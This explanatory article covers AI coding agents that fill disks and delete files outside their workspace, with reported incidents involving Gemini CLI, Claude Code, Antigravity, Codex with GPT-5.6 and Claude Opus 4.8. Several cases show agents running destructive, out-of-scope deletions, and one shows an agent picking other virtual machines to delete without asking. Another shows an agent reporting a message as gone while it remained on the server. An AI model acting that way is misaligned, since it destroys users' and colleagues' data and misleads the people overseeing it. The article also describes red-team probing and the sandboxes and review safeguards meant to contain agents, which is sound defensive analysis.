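# AI agents that fill the disk and delete files outside their workspace

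## What can an agent do to the files on a computer?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands in a computer's shell (the text interface for running programs), and reading the results. Most agents that run on people's own machines write software, though some analyse data or administer systems. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor have millions of users, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

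Agents sometimes delete or overwrite data that nobody asked them to touch. The clearest example is when a disk fills up. An agent can write a lot of data in an afternoon, such as compiled programs, downloaded packages and copies of a dataset. Once no space is left, the next program that tries to write gets the error "no space left on device" (ENOSPC). The agent can then free the space its task needs by deleting other people's files with a single command. A full disk is one form of resource pressure, which is a shortage of storage, memory, computing time or budget that stands between the agent and its goal. Under this pressure, an agent may go beyond what the user asked or allowed in order to finish the task, which is usually called overeagerness.

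### One turn of the loop

The model takes in text and produces text, and has no direct access to the disk. A separate program, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and enforces any limits on them. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), follows a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before sending the request to the model, Codex puts a lot of other text in front of it: general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders Codex may write to and when it should ask permission, and a few lines giving the current folder and the type of shell. The tool list includes a description of the shell, which runs a command and returns the output. The shell tool takes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

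The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool. In Bolin's example, it requests to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file's contents. Codex runs the command, adds the request and the output to everything it sent before, and sends the whole record back to the model. The model can then request an edit, receive the result, and continue this way until it replies with a message that the diagram is in place. One turn may contain hundreds of these rounds, and the user need not read any of them.

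The model therefore depends on the record, which contains very little about deletions. On Linux and macOS, the delete command `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent that removes a folder without first looking inside can't tell from the output whether it held old build files or a year of somebody's work. The record also has a maximum length, the model's context window. As a long session approaches this limit, Codex replaces the record with a shorter version that can omit details, and other harnesses do much the same. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, warns that this shortening can remove the message where a user set a boundary.

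### The user's rights and the user's request

Harnesses usually give the model a shell and their own tools for reading, editing and searching files. The harness implements the file tools, so it can inspect each path before acting. A shell command, however, can start any program on the machine, and Zhong and colleagues point out that the harness's rules for its file tools do not cover what that program does.

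Unless something stricter is in place, the permissions of the user's account determine which files an agent can change or delete. On Linux and similar systems, every program runs under an account, and a command started by the harness runs under the account of the person who started the harness. When the command tries to delete a file, the system checks whether that account may change the folder containing it. Marking the file itself as read-only does not prevent deletion. The check does not consider what the user asked for, so an agent working on a website in one folder can also delete files from the project in the next folder, the family photographs, a directory that synchronises with a cloud drive, and any external disk that the account can write to. Passwords and keys stored in the account can also give the agent access to databases and servers elsewhere.

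Anthropic acknowledges in its security documentation that an agent may have the rights to do more than the user requested. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before writing outside the folder where the user started it, but a shell command that the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* states that the product has no file restrictions configured by default.

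Some products give the agent less access from the start. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes local sessions that run in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and networks a command can reach. It also describes cloud sessions, which work on a copy of the code in an isolated environment instead of on the user's own disk. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compare, three require the user to switch the sandbox on, two have it on by default but can fall back to running a command without it, and one has no sandbox. An administrator may also set a quota, which caps the storage that an account, folder or process can use. A quota limits how much an agent can write but not what it can delete.

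The harness can place a check between the model's request and its execution, and the user chooses which. Names differ from product to product, but the usual modes are these:

- Ask every time: the harness shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before it runs, for most things beyond reading.
- Sandboxed: commands run without a prompt as long as they stay inside the limits that the operating system enforces.
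- Reviewed automatically: a second model examines risky actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe.
- Full access: commands run with all the user's own rights, with no sandbox and no approval.

The sandbox and the approval prompt are separate controls that a user can combine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets technical boundaries, while the approval prompt determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Automatic review replaces the person who answers the prompt, which is why OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Product defaults have been moving toward automatic review. Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in that mode, while older ones started by asking the user. Even with full access, Claude Code normally prompts before running commands that would remove a few critical directories, such as the home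 folder.

### Scope, destruction and reversal

The workspace is the folder or set of resources that the user gave the agent to work in. An out-of-scope action is an action on something the user did not include in the task or the workspace. It is out of scope even if the operating system allows it, because scope depends on what the user meant to hand over. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or shuts down something of value. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort or expense.

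Suppose a user asks an agent to redraw the charts in a project folder. The agent creates a trial image, inspects it and deletes it. This deletion is within the scope of the task and isn't destructive, because the agent made the image itself and the image had no value. Next, the agent deletes an old plotting script that the new one replaces. This is destructive because the script had some value, but the project uses Git, which stores earlier versions of files, so one command can restore it. Then the agent runs short of disk space and deletes a folder of interview recordings from the user's home directory. The recordings had nothing to do with the charts, and no other copy exists. This deletion is out of scope, destructive and irreversible, but the computer allowed it just as it allowed the other two.

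Whether a file is in scope depends on more than its location. Zhong and colleagues note that agents have legitimate reasons to work outside the project folder, since programs read the user's configuration files and package managers write to shared directories. A file inside the workspace can also be out of scope because the user said to leave it alone.

Whether and how easily a user can undo an agent's changes depends mostly on what someone set up beforehand. Git restores only committed versions, so an afternoon of uncommitted edits can be lost even in a folder that uses Git. Zhong and colleagues class restoring files from Git as easy and restoring them from backups as requiring substantial effort. They class personal files without a backup as a total loss. Snapshots and staging let users undo more. A snapshot is a saved state of files that a user can return to, while staging keeps an agent's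 changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them.

An agent can destroy files by accident, without an attacker or a request to destroy anything. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. It also differs from cases where a user orders a folder wiped and later regrets it. Zhong and colleagues exclude these regretted orders from their study of 290 public reports but include attacks. Filtering out hostile text does not prevent accidental destruction, and requiring agents to obey the user's instructions will not help much when those instructions never mentioned the files.

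### What happens to a deleted file

When someone drags a file to the recycle bin, the desktop software moves it to a special folder, where its contents stay intact until someone empties the bin. A command such as `rm`, or the equivalent function in a programming language, calls the operating system's delete operation directly, without first moving the file to the bin. Some commands do send files to the bin, but the agent has to choose one of them. Overwriting a file also bypasses the bin, and it replaces the old contents while keeping the file's name.

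*Solid State Drive Forensics* (Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac, 2019) explains that when a file is deleted from a traditional hard disk, the operating system updates its table of files and marks the area as free. The old data stay on the disk until something else overwrites them, and recovery software can often read them back.

Unlike hard disks, which they have replaced in most laptops, solid-state drives write data in small units called pages but can erase it only in larger units called blocks, and they generally have to erase before they can write again. Waiting to erase until the drive is full would make every write slow, so the operating system sends the drive a command, TRIM, that identifies the areas it no longer needs. The drive's controller can then copy any pages still in use out of a block and erase the block ahead of time, a process known as garbage collection. Some drives return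 zeros for a trimmed area immediately, before physically erasing it, so ordinary recovery software can't read the deleted data. The delay between deletion and TRIM varies. On ext4, a common Linux file system, the system sends the commands in batches, so a deleted file may survive a little longer.

Vieyra and colleagues measured the effect of TRIM on twelve new drives, two of each model, with it turned on for one drive in each pair. They filled each drive in four stages, each time adding 50 gigabytes of data to keep and 10 gigabytes to delete. At each stage they deleted the 10 gigabytes without using the recycle bin and searched a complete copy of the drive for the deleted text. The recoverable share ranged from a fraction of a percent to nearly everything, depending on the drive, and was much lower with TRIM on. Even the drives with TRIM off lost a good part of the deleted data. In earlier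 tests, reported in *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention*, King and Vidas (2011) found a sharper difference for large files, with almost nothing surviving when TRIM was on and almost everything when it was off.

*Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs* (Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah, 2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which the better of two programs recovered intact 81 of the 88 files deleted from two solid-state drives. TRIM was off on the external drive, so the experiment provides little evidence about a laptop's internal drive with TRIM working. The recovery was also laborious, perhaps too much so for someone looking for one lost folder. On the external drive, the better program ran for more than a day and a half and returned over 19,000 files, because it also recovered data from the drive's earlier use. The files also lose their original names, because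 the technique, file carving, reconstructs their contents from raw bytes.

Vieyra and colleagues copied each drive immediately after the deletion, again after an hour, and again after eight more hours of idling, and the copies matched every time. But each new round of adding and deleting data reduced what they could recover from earlier rounds. A person who notices a mistaken deletion can stop using the machine at once, but an agent in the middle of a task keeps writing data. If it deleted the files to make room, its next step is to fill the space they occupied.

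## What happens when an agent runs out of disk space?

An agent writes far more to disk than the files its user asked for. To change a few lines of a program, it may download packages, compile the whole project and run the tests, and each step leaves files behind. Most of these files are useful only briefly, but they stay on the disk until a person or program deletes them.

### How agents fill disks

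Build products, the files that a compiler keeps to make the next build faster, take up a lot of this space. Cursor's sandbox caches them in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. In the forum post *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*, this cache measured 999 GB in a single container (an isolated environment with its own files). The sandbox had apparently stored the full output of the same Rust builds many times. In *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, shell commands failed when the cache reached only 2.9 GB, because the machine allowed so little space for temporary files. Another user in that thread had a project whose build alone took 40 GB.

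Containers can also fill the disk. Docker, which many developers use to run them, says in its documentation that it generally keeps unused images, containers and volumes until someone explicitly removes them. An image is the packaged set of files from which a container starts, so an agent that rebuilds one after every edit can leave many old copies. Machine-learning jobs also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. OpenPipe's *Deleting Checkpoints* describes training jobs that save 80 to 150 MB at every step for thousands of steps, and 2,000 steps at 100 MB each would take up 200 GB.

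Logs and loops can fill a disk much faster. A Claude Code user, asgare, in *[BUG] Critical*, reported a logging loop, probably in code the agent had written, that created hundreds of log files and used all the processor's time. The harness can also fill the disk without any action by the model. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a user complains that Codex's own logging keeps filling the disk. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which the part of Claude Code that collects task output began reading its own file in an endless loop and wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes, filling the disk. A proposed patch, *Fix*, traces such growth to a file writer that sets no maximum file size, and mentions single files of 271 GB to 1 TB. One user's 2 TB disk filled up at least six times in a month, the last time after a single session had written 537 GB.

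When the harness writes the data, the model's record of the session contains no command that created it. An agent investigating the full disk may therefore find hundreds of gigabytes of files and have no way to tell that they came from its own session.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched agents use up resources in a live setting. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to a shell, email, chat and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage and unrestricted shell access. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

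One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch that file for changes, so that each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running. It had handled a simpler request well, watching its files for about three minutes and stopping when nothing changed. In another attempt, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves.

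In a second test, a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a memory file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The agents had not told their owner about the growing files. Ten attachments total only about 100 MB, so the server may well have reached some limit other than the 20 GB disk. The researchers provoked both incidents, and no agent deleted anything to recover space in either one.

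There is little data on how often agents exhaust resources in ordinary work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag excessive use of resources in the logs of coding agents. On code-writing tasks, it flagged 1% of GPT-5's runs with the harness smolagents, 5% with OpenHands and 35% with Agno. It flagged none of the runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harness evidently makes a large difference, but the measure counts endless loops and repeated failed commands as well as large files, so it doesn't show how often agents fill the disk.

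### From the failed write to the retry

When the disk is full, some programs print an error and stop. Others leave a half-written file, or fail several steps later with an unrelated error message. A program that saves a file by emptying it and then writing the new contents may leave it empty. *Prevent Claude Code Temp File Accumulation* warns that Claude Code's own configuration file can end up empty when the temporary folder fills, which destroys the user's login tokens and project settings. Cursor's staff have acknowledged that their agent can behave unpredictably when space is low.

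Even a clear error message doesn't identify what filled the disk or how much more space the program needs. The disk may even have free space left, because many Linux file systems have a fixed number of inodes, the records that describe individual files, and return the same error when these run out. This can happen when a program leaves huge numbers of tiny files, and deleting one large checkpoint file would then free only one inode.

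The agent usually looks next for whatever takes up the most space. The command `df` reports the free space on each disk or partition, and `du` adds up the size of each folder and lists it with the folder's path. Neither changes anything, but the agent soon searches outside the workspace, because the largest folders are often elsewhere.

*Using Claude to free 200GB from a full disk* (2026) gives an example of such a list. The owner of a nearly full Mac asked Claude to analyse the disk and freed about 200 GB. More than half was Docker data, and the rest included Python environments, package caches, unused language models and old test results. The owner had asked for a cleanup and could judge what was still needed, whereas an agent that finds the same list halfway through another task has to judge this itself. It can usually download a package cache again, but test results may take days to reproduce,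 and a Docker volume may hold a database.

At this point the agent may guess from their names which folders it can delete. This is reasonable, since a folder called "cache", "tmp" or "old" is disposable on most machines, but nothing enforces the convention. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of a system's production credentials, while tidying a small directory. Zhong and colleagues list a similar case in which Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted a folder called `.git.bak` that held the local history of a project. The user could recover it only from a snapshot. Neither case involved a full disk. When the disk is full, the agent also has reason to consider folder size, and if it starts with the largest folders, it will soon reach datasets and checkpoints.

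An agent can delete a file with one command, but that doesn't always free space. On Linux and macOS, a deleted file keeps taking up space until every program that has it open closes it. The user who complained about Codex's logs in *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open* had to write a script that both removed the log file and ended the Codex processes. An agent that deletes a large file and sees no change in free space could decide to delete more, or it could kill the program that has the file open.

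Finally, the agent repeats the command that failed. If it now succeeds, the problem appears solved, and the agent's closing message may mention only the finished task. But if a runaway process filled the disk, the disk will fill again. At the rate in the 696 GB case, the space freed by deleting a 15 GB folder would last about thirty seconds.

### Which steps have occurred together

Users have reported many times that agents or their harnesses filled a disk and that commands then failed. There are also well-documented cases of agents deleting valuable files. However, there does not appear to be a well-documented public case in which an agent deleted somebody else's files because it needed the space.

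Zhong and colleagues give a one-line description of each of their 290 reports, and in more than 240 of these descriptions no agent deletes files to free space on a full disk. In the closest case, Cursor's agent wrote a backup script that copied a folder into itself repeatedly until it reached the maximum path length on Windows, and the whole project folder was then deleted. As far as the description shows, the disk still had space. In another report, the Codex app for Windows deleted documents and desktop files after the sandbox had denied it access to something. In a third, Claude Code deleted the output of a job that had run for eleven hours and restarted the job while the user slept, but the description gives no reason for the deletion.

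One-line descriptions can easily leave out why the agent deleted files, and the users may not have known. A user who finds a folder missing can often find the command that removed it, but must read through the session to learn that an earlier write had failed. In one of the reports, the logs didn't even include the exact command.

Other sources describe agents deleting data when they were not short of disk space. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, in which an agent had permission to remove three named virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped active processes and force-deleted coding workspaces. Shapira and colleagues saw the agent Ash wipe its whole local email setup because it had no tool for deleting a single message. A researcher who did not own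 Ash had pressed it to delete the message and approved the reset. Ash reported that the message was gone, but it was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

Experiments have not yet shown the full sequence either, in which an agent runs out of disk space and deletes files outside its workspace to free some. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents seven kinds of ordinary error, such as a missing file or a refused permission, and found that agents often responded by searching or changing things well beyond the task. They did not test a full disk. The closest error they tested was a rate limit, which is also a shortage, but an agent can't relieve it by deleting someone's files. The full sequence is therefore a plausible inference from steps that people have mostly observed separately. It would be easy to test with a small disk and a folder outside the workspace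 that the agent could delete to free space.

### A 100 GB disk with 3 GB free

Suppose an agent needs 12 GB of disk space to convert a dataset, but its 100 GB disk has only 3 GB free, so it is 9 GB short. Its own temporary files from earlier in the session take up 4 GB. A 15 GB folder outside the workspace, called "cache", holds the only checkpoints of a training job that a colleague started ten days ago.

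The agent can delete its own temporary files without asking if it has a record of creating them and no running command still needs them. Deleting them leaves 7 GB free, which is still 5 GB less than the agent needs.

Deleting the "cache" folder would leave 18 GB free even if the agent kept its own files, so the conversion would succeed with 6 GB to spare. The colleague's job might continue for a while, since the model it is training is in memory, but if it crashed, it would have to start again from the beginning, losing ten days of computing. The agent's user might never hear about the loss.

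Moving the colleague's folder instead of deleting it frees no space if the folder stays on the same disk, because the system only changes its path. Moving it to a second disk would free space, but that means copying the folder and then deleting the original, so the agent must check that the copy is complete before it deletes anything. The training job would also still look for its checkpoints in the old location. If the agent has permission to use a second disk, it is better off writing its own 12 GB there and leaving the colleague's folder alone.

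Without a second disk, the agent can try to reduce the space the task needs. Much of the 12 GB may be intermediate data. If so, the agent could convert the dataset in three parts of 4 GB each and delete the intermediate files after each part. This would stay within the 7 GB available as long as the finished output is small. It takes longer but gives the same result. Converting only half of the dataset would also fit, but the user asked for all of it, so the agent would need the user's agreement.

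If none of this works, the agent should stop and ask the user. It could report, for example, that it has deleted its own temporary files but is still 5 GB short, and that it did not create the largest folder it found. The user may be asleep, so the task may have to wait until morning. The user may also know no more about the folder than the agent does, and reply that it is surely a cache and safe to delete. The agent can reduce this risk by looking inside the folder first and reporting what it finds, such as files with names like `step-40000` that changed ten minutes ago.

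A rough calculation shows why a confident guess isn't enough. Say that waiting loses eight hours and that deleting the checkpoints would lose 240 hours of computing. If one hour counts the same in both cases, deleting has the lower expected loss only when the chance that the folder matters is below 8/240, or about 3%. An agent that is 95% sure the folder is disposable should still wait. The calculation also favors deletion, because it assumes the agent may trade the colleague's loss against its user's convenience. A lower expected loss would not give the agent permission to delete the folder.

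### Why a full disk is unlike other errors

When a disk is full, an agent can free space immediately by deleting almost any large file on it, whatever caused the shortage. An agent trying to finish its task therefore has a reason to delete files unrelated to that task. Most other errors need a particular repair. For example, a missing package has to be installed, and a failing test requires a change to the program or the test.

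The agent also has little information about whose files they are or whether anyone still needs them. Linux records which account owns each file, but on a personal computer nearly everything belongs to the same account, including the work of other agents running in parallel. A file's modification date doesn't show whether anyone still needs it, since an archive of finished work may be both old and irreplaceable. Similarly, Docker counts a volume as "unused" when no container refers to it, but the volume may still hold the data of a database whose container someone removed last week.

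A lack of disk space also weakens the usual protections against mistaken deletion. Moving a folder to the recycle bin normally frees no space until someone empties the bin, and deleting files normally frees no space while a snapshot still preserves them. An agent that tries reversible deletion first will still have a full disk, and only permanent deletion will let it continue. Making a backup first or saving uncommitted work in Git also takes space that the disk doesn't have.

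A full disk may also prevent the system from recording what happened. Logs stop growing or lose their latest entries, and scheduled backups to the same disk fail. Other programs hit the same error, so the colleague's training job may be unable to save its next checkpoint while the agent waits for an answer. Stopping to ask is safer for the files already on the disk, but it leaves everyone else short of space. Before it waits, the agent should therefore delete its own temporary files and stop any runaway process it started. With a quota on its files, the agent would run out of space before other users did.

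## How does a routine cleanup erase the wrong files?

In most of the well-documented losses, the agent set out to delete or move something harmless, often its own leftover files, and the command affected other files. The agent was not short of disk space and had not decided that the lost files were worthless. A deletion command acts on whatever its path refers to when it runs. The agent can only infer what that is from the text of the path and its record of earlier steps, and either can be misleading.

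### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying Gemini CLI on Windows. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was running in and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files into it. It ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, and then `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk means every file in the current folder, and the two dots mean the folder one level up. Gupta could not find the new folder afterwards. When he asked the agent to reverse the move, it could not find the files.

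According to Gupta, `mkdir` had failed and the agent had not noticed. On Windows, `move notes.txt archive` puts the file into the folder "archive" if there is one, and otherwise renames the file to "archive". Moving a second file the same way can then overwrite the first. If this happened to each of Gupta's files in turn, only the last one would survive. *Incident 1178* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the same account.

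It is doubtful that the files were overwritten, though. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had used AI for the analysis. Readers on Hacker News disputed his explanation. One said Windows refuses to move several files to a destination that isn't a folder, while another said it creates the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new name, but the output of the agent's commands showed no such file. The files may have ended up somewhere the harness did not let the agent search.

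The evidence for the unnoticed failure is better, because Gupta published a log of the session, in which the agent moved the files without first checking that the folder existed. An agent normally learns that a command failed from an error message or from the exit status, a number the command returns when it ends, with zero meaning success. In many shells `mkdir` prints nothing when it works, so if the harness passes on neither, a failed `mkdir` looks the same in the record as a successful one. One reader suspected that the harness had blocked the command because the new folder lay outside the project. Whatever the cause, listing the parent folder before the move would have revealed the problem.

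In its last messages, the agent wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and shown "gross incompetence". Gupta also answered questions from Mashable, and the blog *Tech Teacher* copied Mashable's article under the title *Google Gemini deletes users code* (2025). He lost experiments but not his main projects, because he had been working in a separate test folder. WinBuzzer reports that he filed a bug report, but gives no explanation from Google.

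### Paths that the shell rewrites

A shell replaces certain abbreviations in a command before running it. On macOS and Linux, it replaces a tilde (`~`) at the start of a path with the full path of the user's home directory, which contains the desktop, documents and most personal settings. The program that deletes files receives only the full path.

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository, a project folder that Git tracks. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, gives the command that the agent ran:

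`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The `-r` option deletes folders and everything inside them, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The first three names are folders in the repository, but the fourth, `~/`, is the user's whole home directory. The user lost the files on the desktop, the Keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude's login credentials. When the user showed Claude the log, it replied "I found the problem and it's really bad" and identified the `~/` at the end.

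The post contains the command but not the rest of the session, and the user did not say whether they had approved the command. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* dates the post to 8 December and adds details such as the wording of a prompt and a failed recovery attempt. Those details need some caution because Docker uses the case to advertise its own sandbox. Neither account quotes a response from Anthropic.

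Nobody has established why the model wrote `~/`. Docker suggests that it may have taken the home directory to be part of the cleanup, or copied a pattern from its training data. Another bug that Docker describes suggests a simpler explanation. According to a report from 28 November 2025, Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove this folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home directory. If the December user's repository also contained such a folder, a listing could have shown `~/` next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`. An agent that copied the four names into one command would have produced exactly the command in the post. This is only a guess, but it would make the error easy to make. The safe way to refer to such a folder is `./~`, because the shell then looks in the current folder and doesn't replace the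 tilde.

Docker recounts a similar report from October 2025, in which the developer Mike Wolak found that Claude Code had run a deletion starting from the root, the folder that contains everything else on the system. Wolak's ordinary user account could not change system folders, so the log held thousands of "Permission denied" messages for them, but his own files were gone. He had not turned off Claude Code's permission checks. An approval prompt generally shows a command as the model wrote it, before the shell expands it, so a person may approve a short, ordinary-looking command without seeing which files it will match.

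In late 2025, Google's Antigravity emptied a Windows user's D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. The user, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who asked to be called Tassos M, was using the agent to build a program that would sort his photos by rating. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `/s` option includes all subfolders, `/q` turns off the request for confirmation, and `d:\` is the root of the drive. The agent had apparently meant to delete a folder inside the project, such as `.vite`, where a common web-development tool keeps its cache.

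How-To Geek attributes this to a path-parsing error but doesn't specify the error. A case from February 2026 shows one way it can happen. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders and lost the contents of an F: drive, including project files and Docker data. The script ran in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, and passed the deletion to the older one, `cmd`. It put a backslash before each quotation mark around the path. Some programs treat a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text, but PowerShell doesn't, so the quoted text can end immediately after the backslash. On Windows, a backslash on its own is a valid path to the root of the current drive.

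The command in Tassos's case also uses `cmd` syntax, so the same kind of quoting error could have cut his path short, although no published log shows whether it did. Saw_Moe reports another loss in Antigravity that involved `cmd` in a post on Google's forum, *Claude deleted my one week work!*. The agent was trying to delete a single folder called `[id]` but removed the whole web application around it. Google's staff apologised and passed the case to an internal team.

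Tassos's account is fairly well supported. The Register interviewed him for *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), and he published a video of the agent's console. He had been using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking, and he accepted part of the blame. When asked whether it had permission, the agent wrote "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that" and said that its command had wrongly targeted the root of the drive. Google told The Register that it knew of the report and was investigating, but did not give a cause. Recovery software could not restore most of the lost media files, but Tassos had copies of most of his data on another drive.

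### GPT-5.6 and the HOME variable

A shell also replaces the names of variables with their values. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. On macOS and Linux, the variable `HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory. Developers sometimes set `HOME` to an empty temporary folder so that a program under test writes its settings there instead of changing the real ones. They delete the temporary folder after the test.

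On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) says that he was running Codex in its Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy, and that the files were deleted during a cleanup. Codex had started a second agent to review the work, and that agent reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted a large part of his files.

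Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 16 July 2026). He said the model had tried to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory and then made "an honest mistake" by deleting the real home directory. In a longer statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he said that this happened "extremely rarely" and that OpenAI did not want it to happen even when a user had turned the safeguards off.

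This is the only one of these cases in which the vendor has publicly confirmed the faulty step. Some retellings describe that step slightly wrong. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, for example, says the model "clears" the variable, but clearing a variable deletes no files. The files are deleted when a delete command uses the variable while it holds the wrong path.

Sottiaux did not publish the commands, but one likely sequence is easy to reproduce without deleting anything. Suppose that a user called Ana has the home directory `/home/ana`. In the trace below, the word `echo` makes the shell print the delete command instead of running it. The agent first points `HOME` at a temporary folder and checks what a later cleanup would delete:

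```
$ export HOME=/tmp/trial
$ echo rm -rf "$HOME"
rm -rf /tmp/trial
```

The result is what the agent intended. It now runs its test, reads the output and returns to the cleanup a few steps later. Many harnesses start a new shell for each command, and a new shell does not keep a variable that an earlier one set:

```
$ echo rm -rf "$HOME"
rm -rf /home/ana
```

The agent wrote the same line twice, and its record doesn't show that the value changed in between. Without `echo`, the second line would delete Ana's home directory. Because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, the agent could then continue as if it had removed a temporary folder.

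If the agent had invented a new variable name for the temporary folder, such as `TRIAL`, the same mistake would not have deleted Ana's files. `TRIAL` would have had no value in the new shell, so `rm -rf "$TRIAL"` would have deleted nothing. A new name can still be dangerous. If the agent writes `rm -rf "$TRIAL"/*` to empty the folder and `TRIAL` has no value, the shell reads the path as `/*`, which means everything in the system's root directory. Careful programmers write `"${TRIAL:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. That precaution would not have helped with `HOME`, which always has a value and in this case had the wrong one.

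The recorded command in Shumer's case contained the full path instead of the variable. Either the shell had already filled in the value when the command was recorded, or the model had filled it in itself. In the second case, the shell worked as expected and the model wrote the wrong folder.

In July OpenAI promised to update the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users toward safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the harness. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, in August OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added training against destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. Both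 are brief second-hand accounts, and neither explains how the check works or how much rarer the deletions have become.

The rule about variables directly addresses the sequence in the trace. A check on the target could catch more, including a stray `~/`, if it examines the path after the shell expands it. Neither would necessarily prevent the other losses that users blamed on GPT-5.6. One engineer reported that the model had deleted a production database, which has no obvious connection to `HOME`. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* links the deletions to a warning in OpenAI's system card that the model may take destructive steps instead of asking the user. The warning concerns actions the model chooses, as when it substituted other virtual machines for the ones it could not find, whereas Sottiaux described a mistake.

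A later report fits OpenAI's explanation even less well. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user wrote that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac had emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app. The friend was not using full access. The sandbox allowed writing only in one subfolder of Documents, the agent had to ask for approval, and the task was to fill in a spreadsheet. The session log contained no command that deleted or moved the missing files, so although the timing is suspicious, the loss could have come from the app itself or from something unrelated, such as a change in how the Mac synced the folder with iCloud.

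### Cleanup scripts that run the wrong text

Claude made a related mistake with variables in August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, so he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete it when the agent finished. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Guillemot rejected the first version as too complicated because it tried to detect which agents were still running. Claude then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the new version. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8.

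Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise dangerous targets, including the home directory. A variable collision, in which two pieces of code use the same name for different values, turned the test into a real deletion. Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory and about a week of work. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, but a stronger model could have made the same error. A safer test would have used `echo`, or a temporary folder of worthless files in place of the home directory.

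Guillemot recovered more than most victims. In his thread *Bad news* (2026), he says that many of the files were on GitHub and that fragments of others survived in session logs, temporary folders and extra copies of his projects. He used Codex to piece the fragments together.

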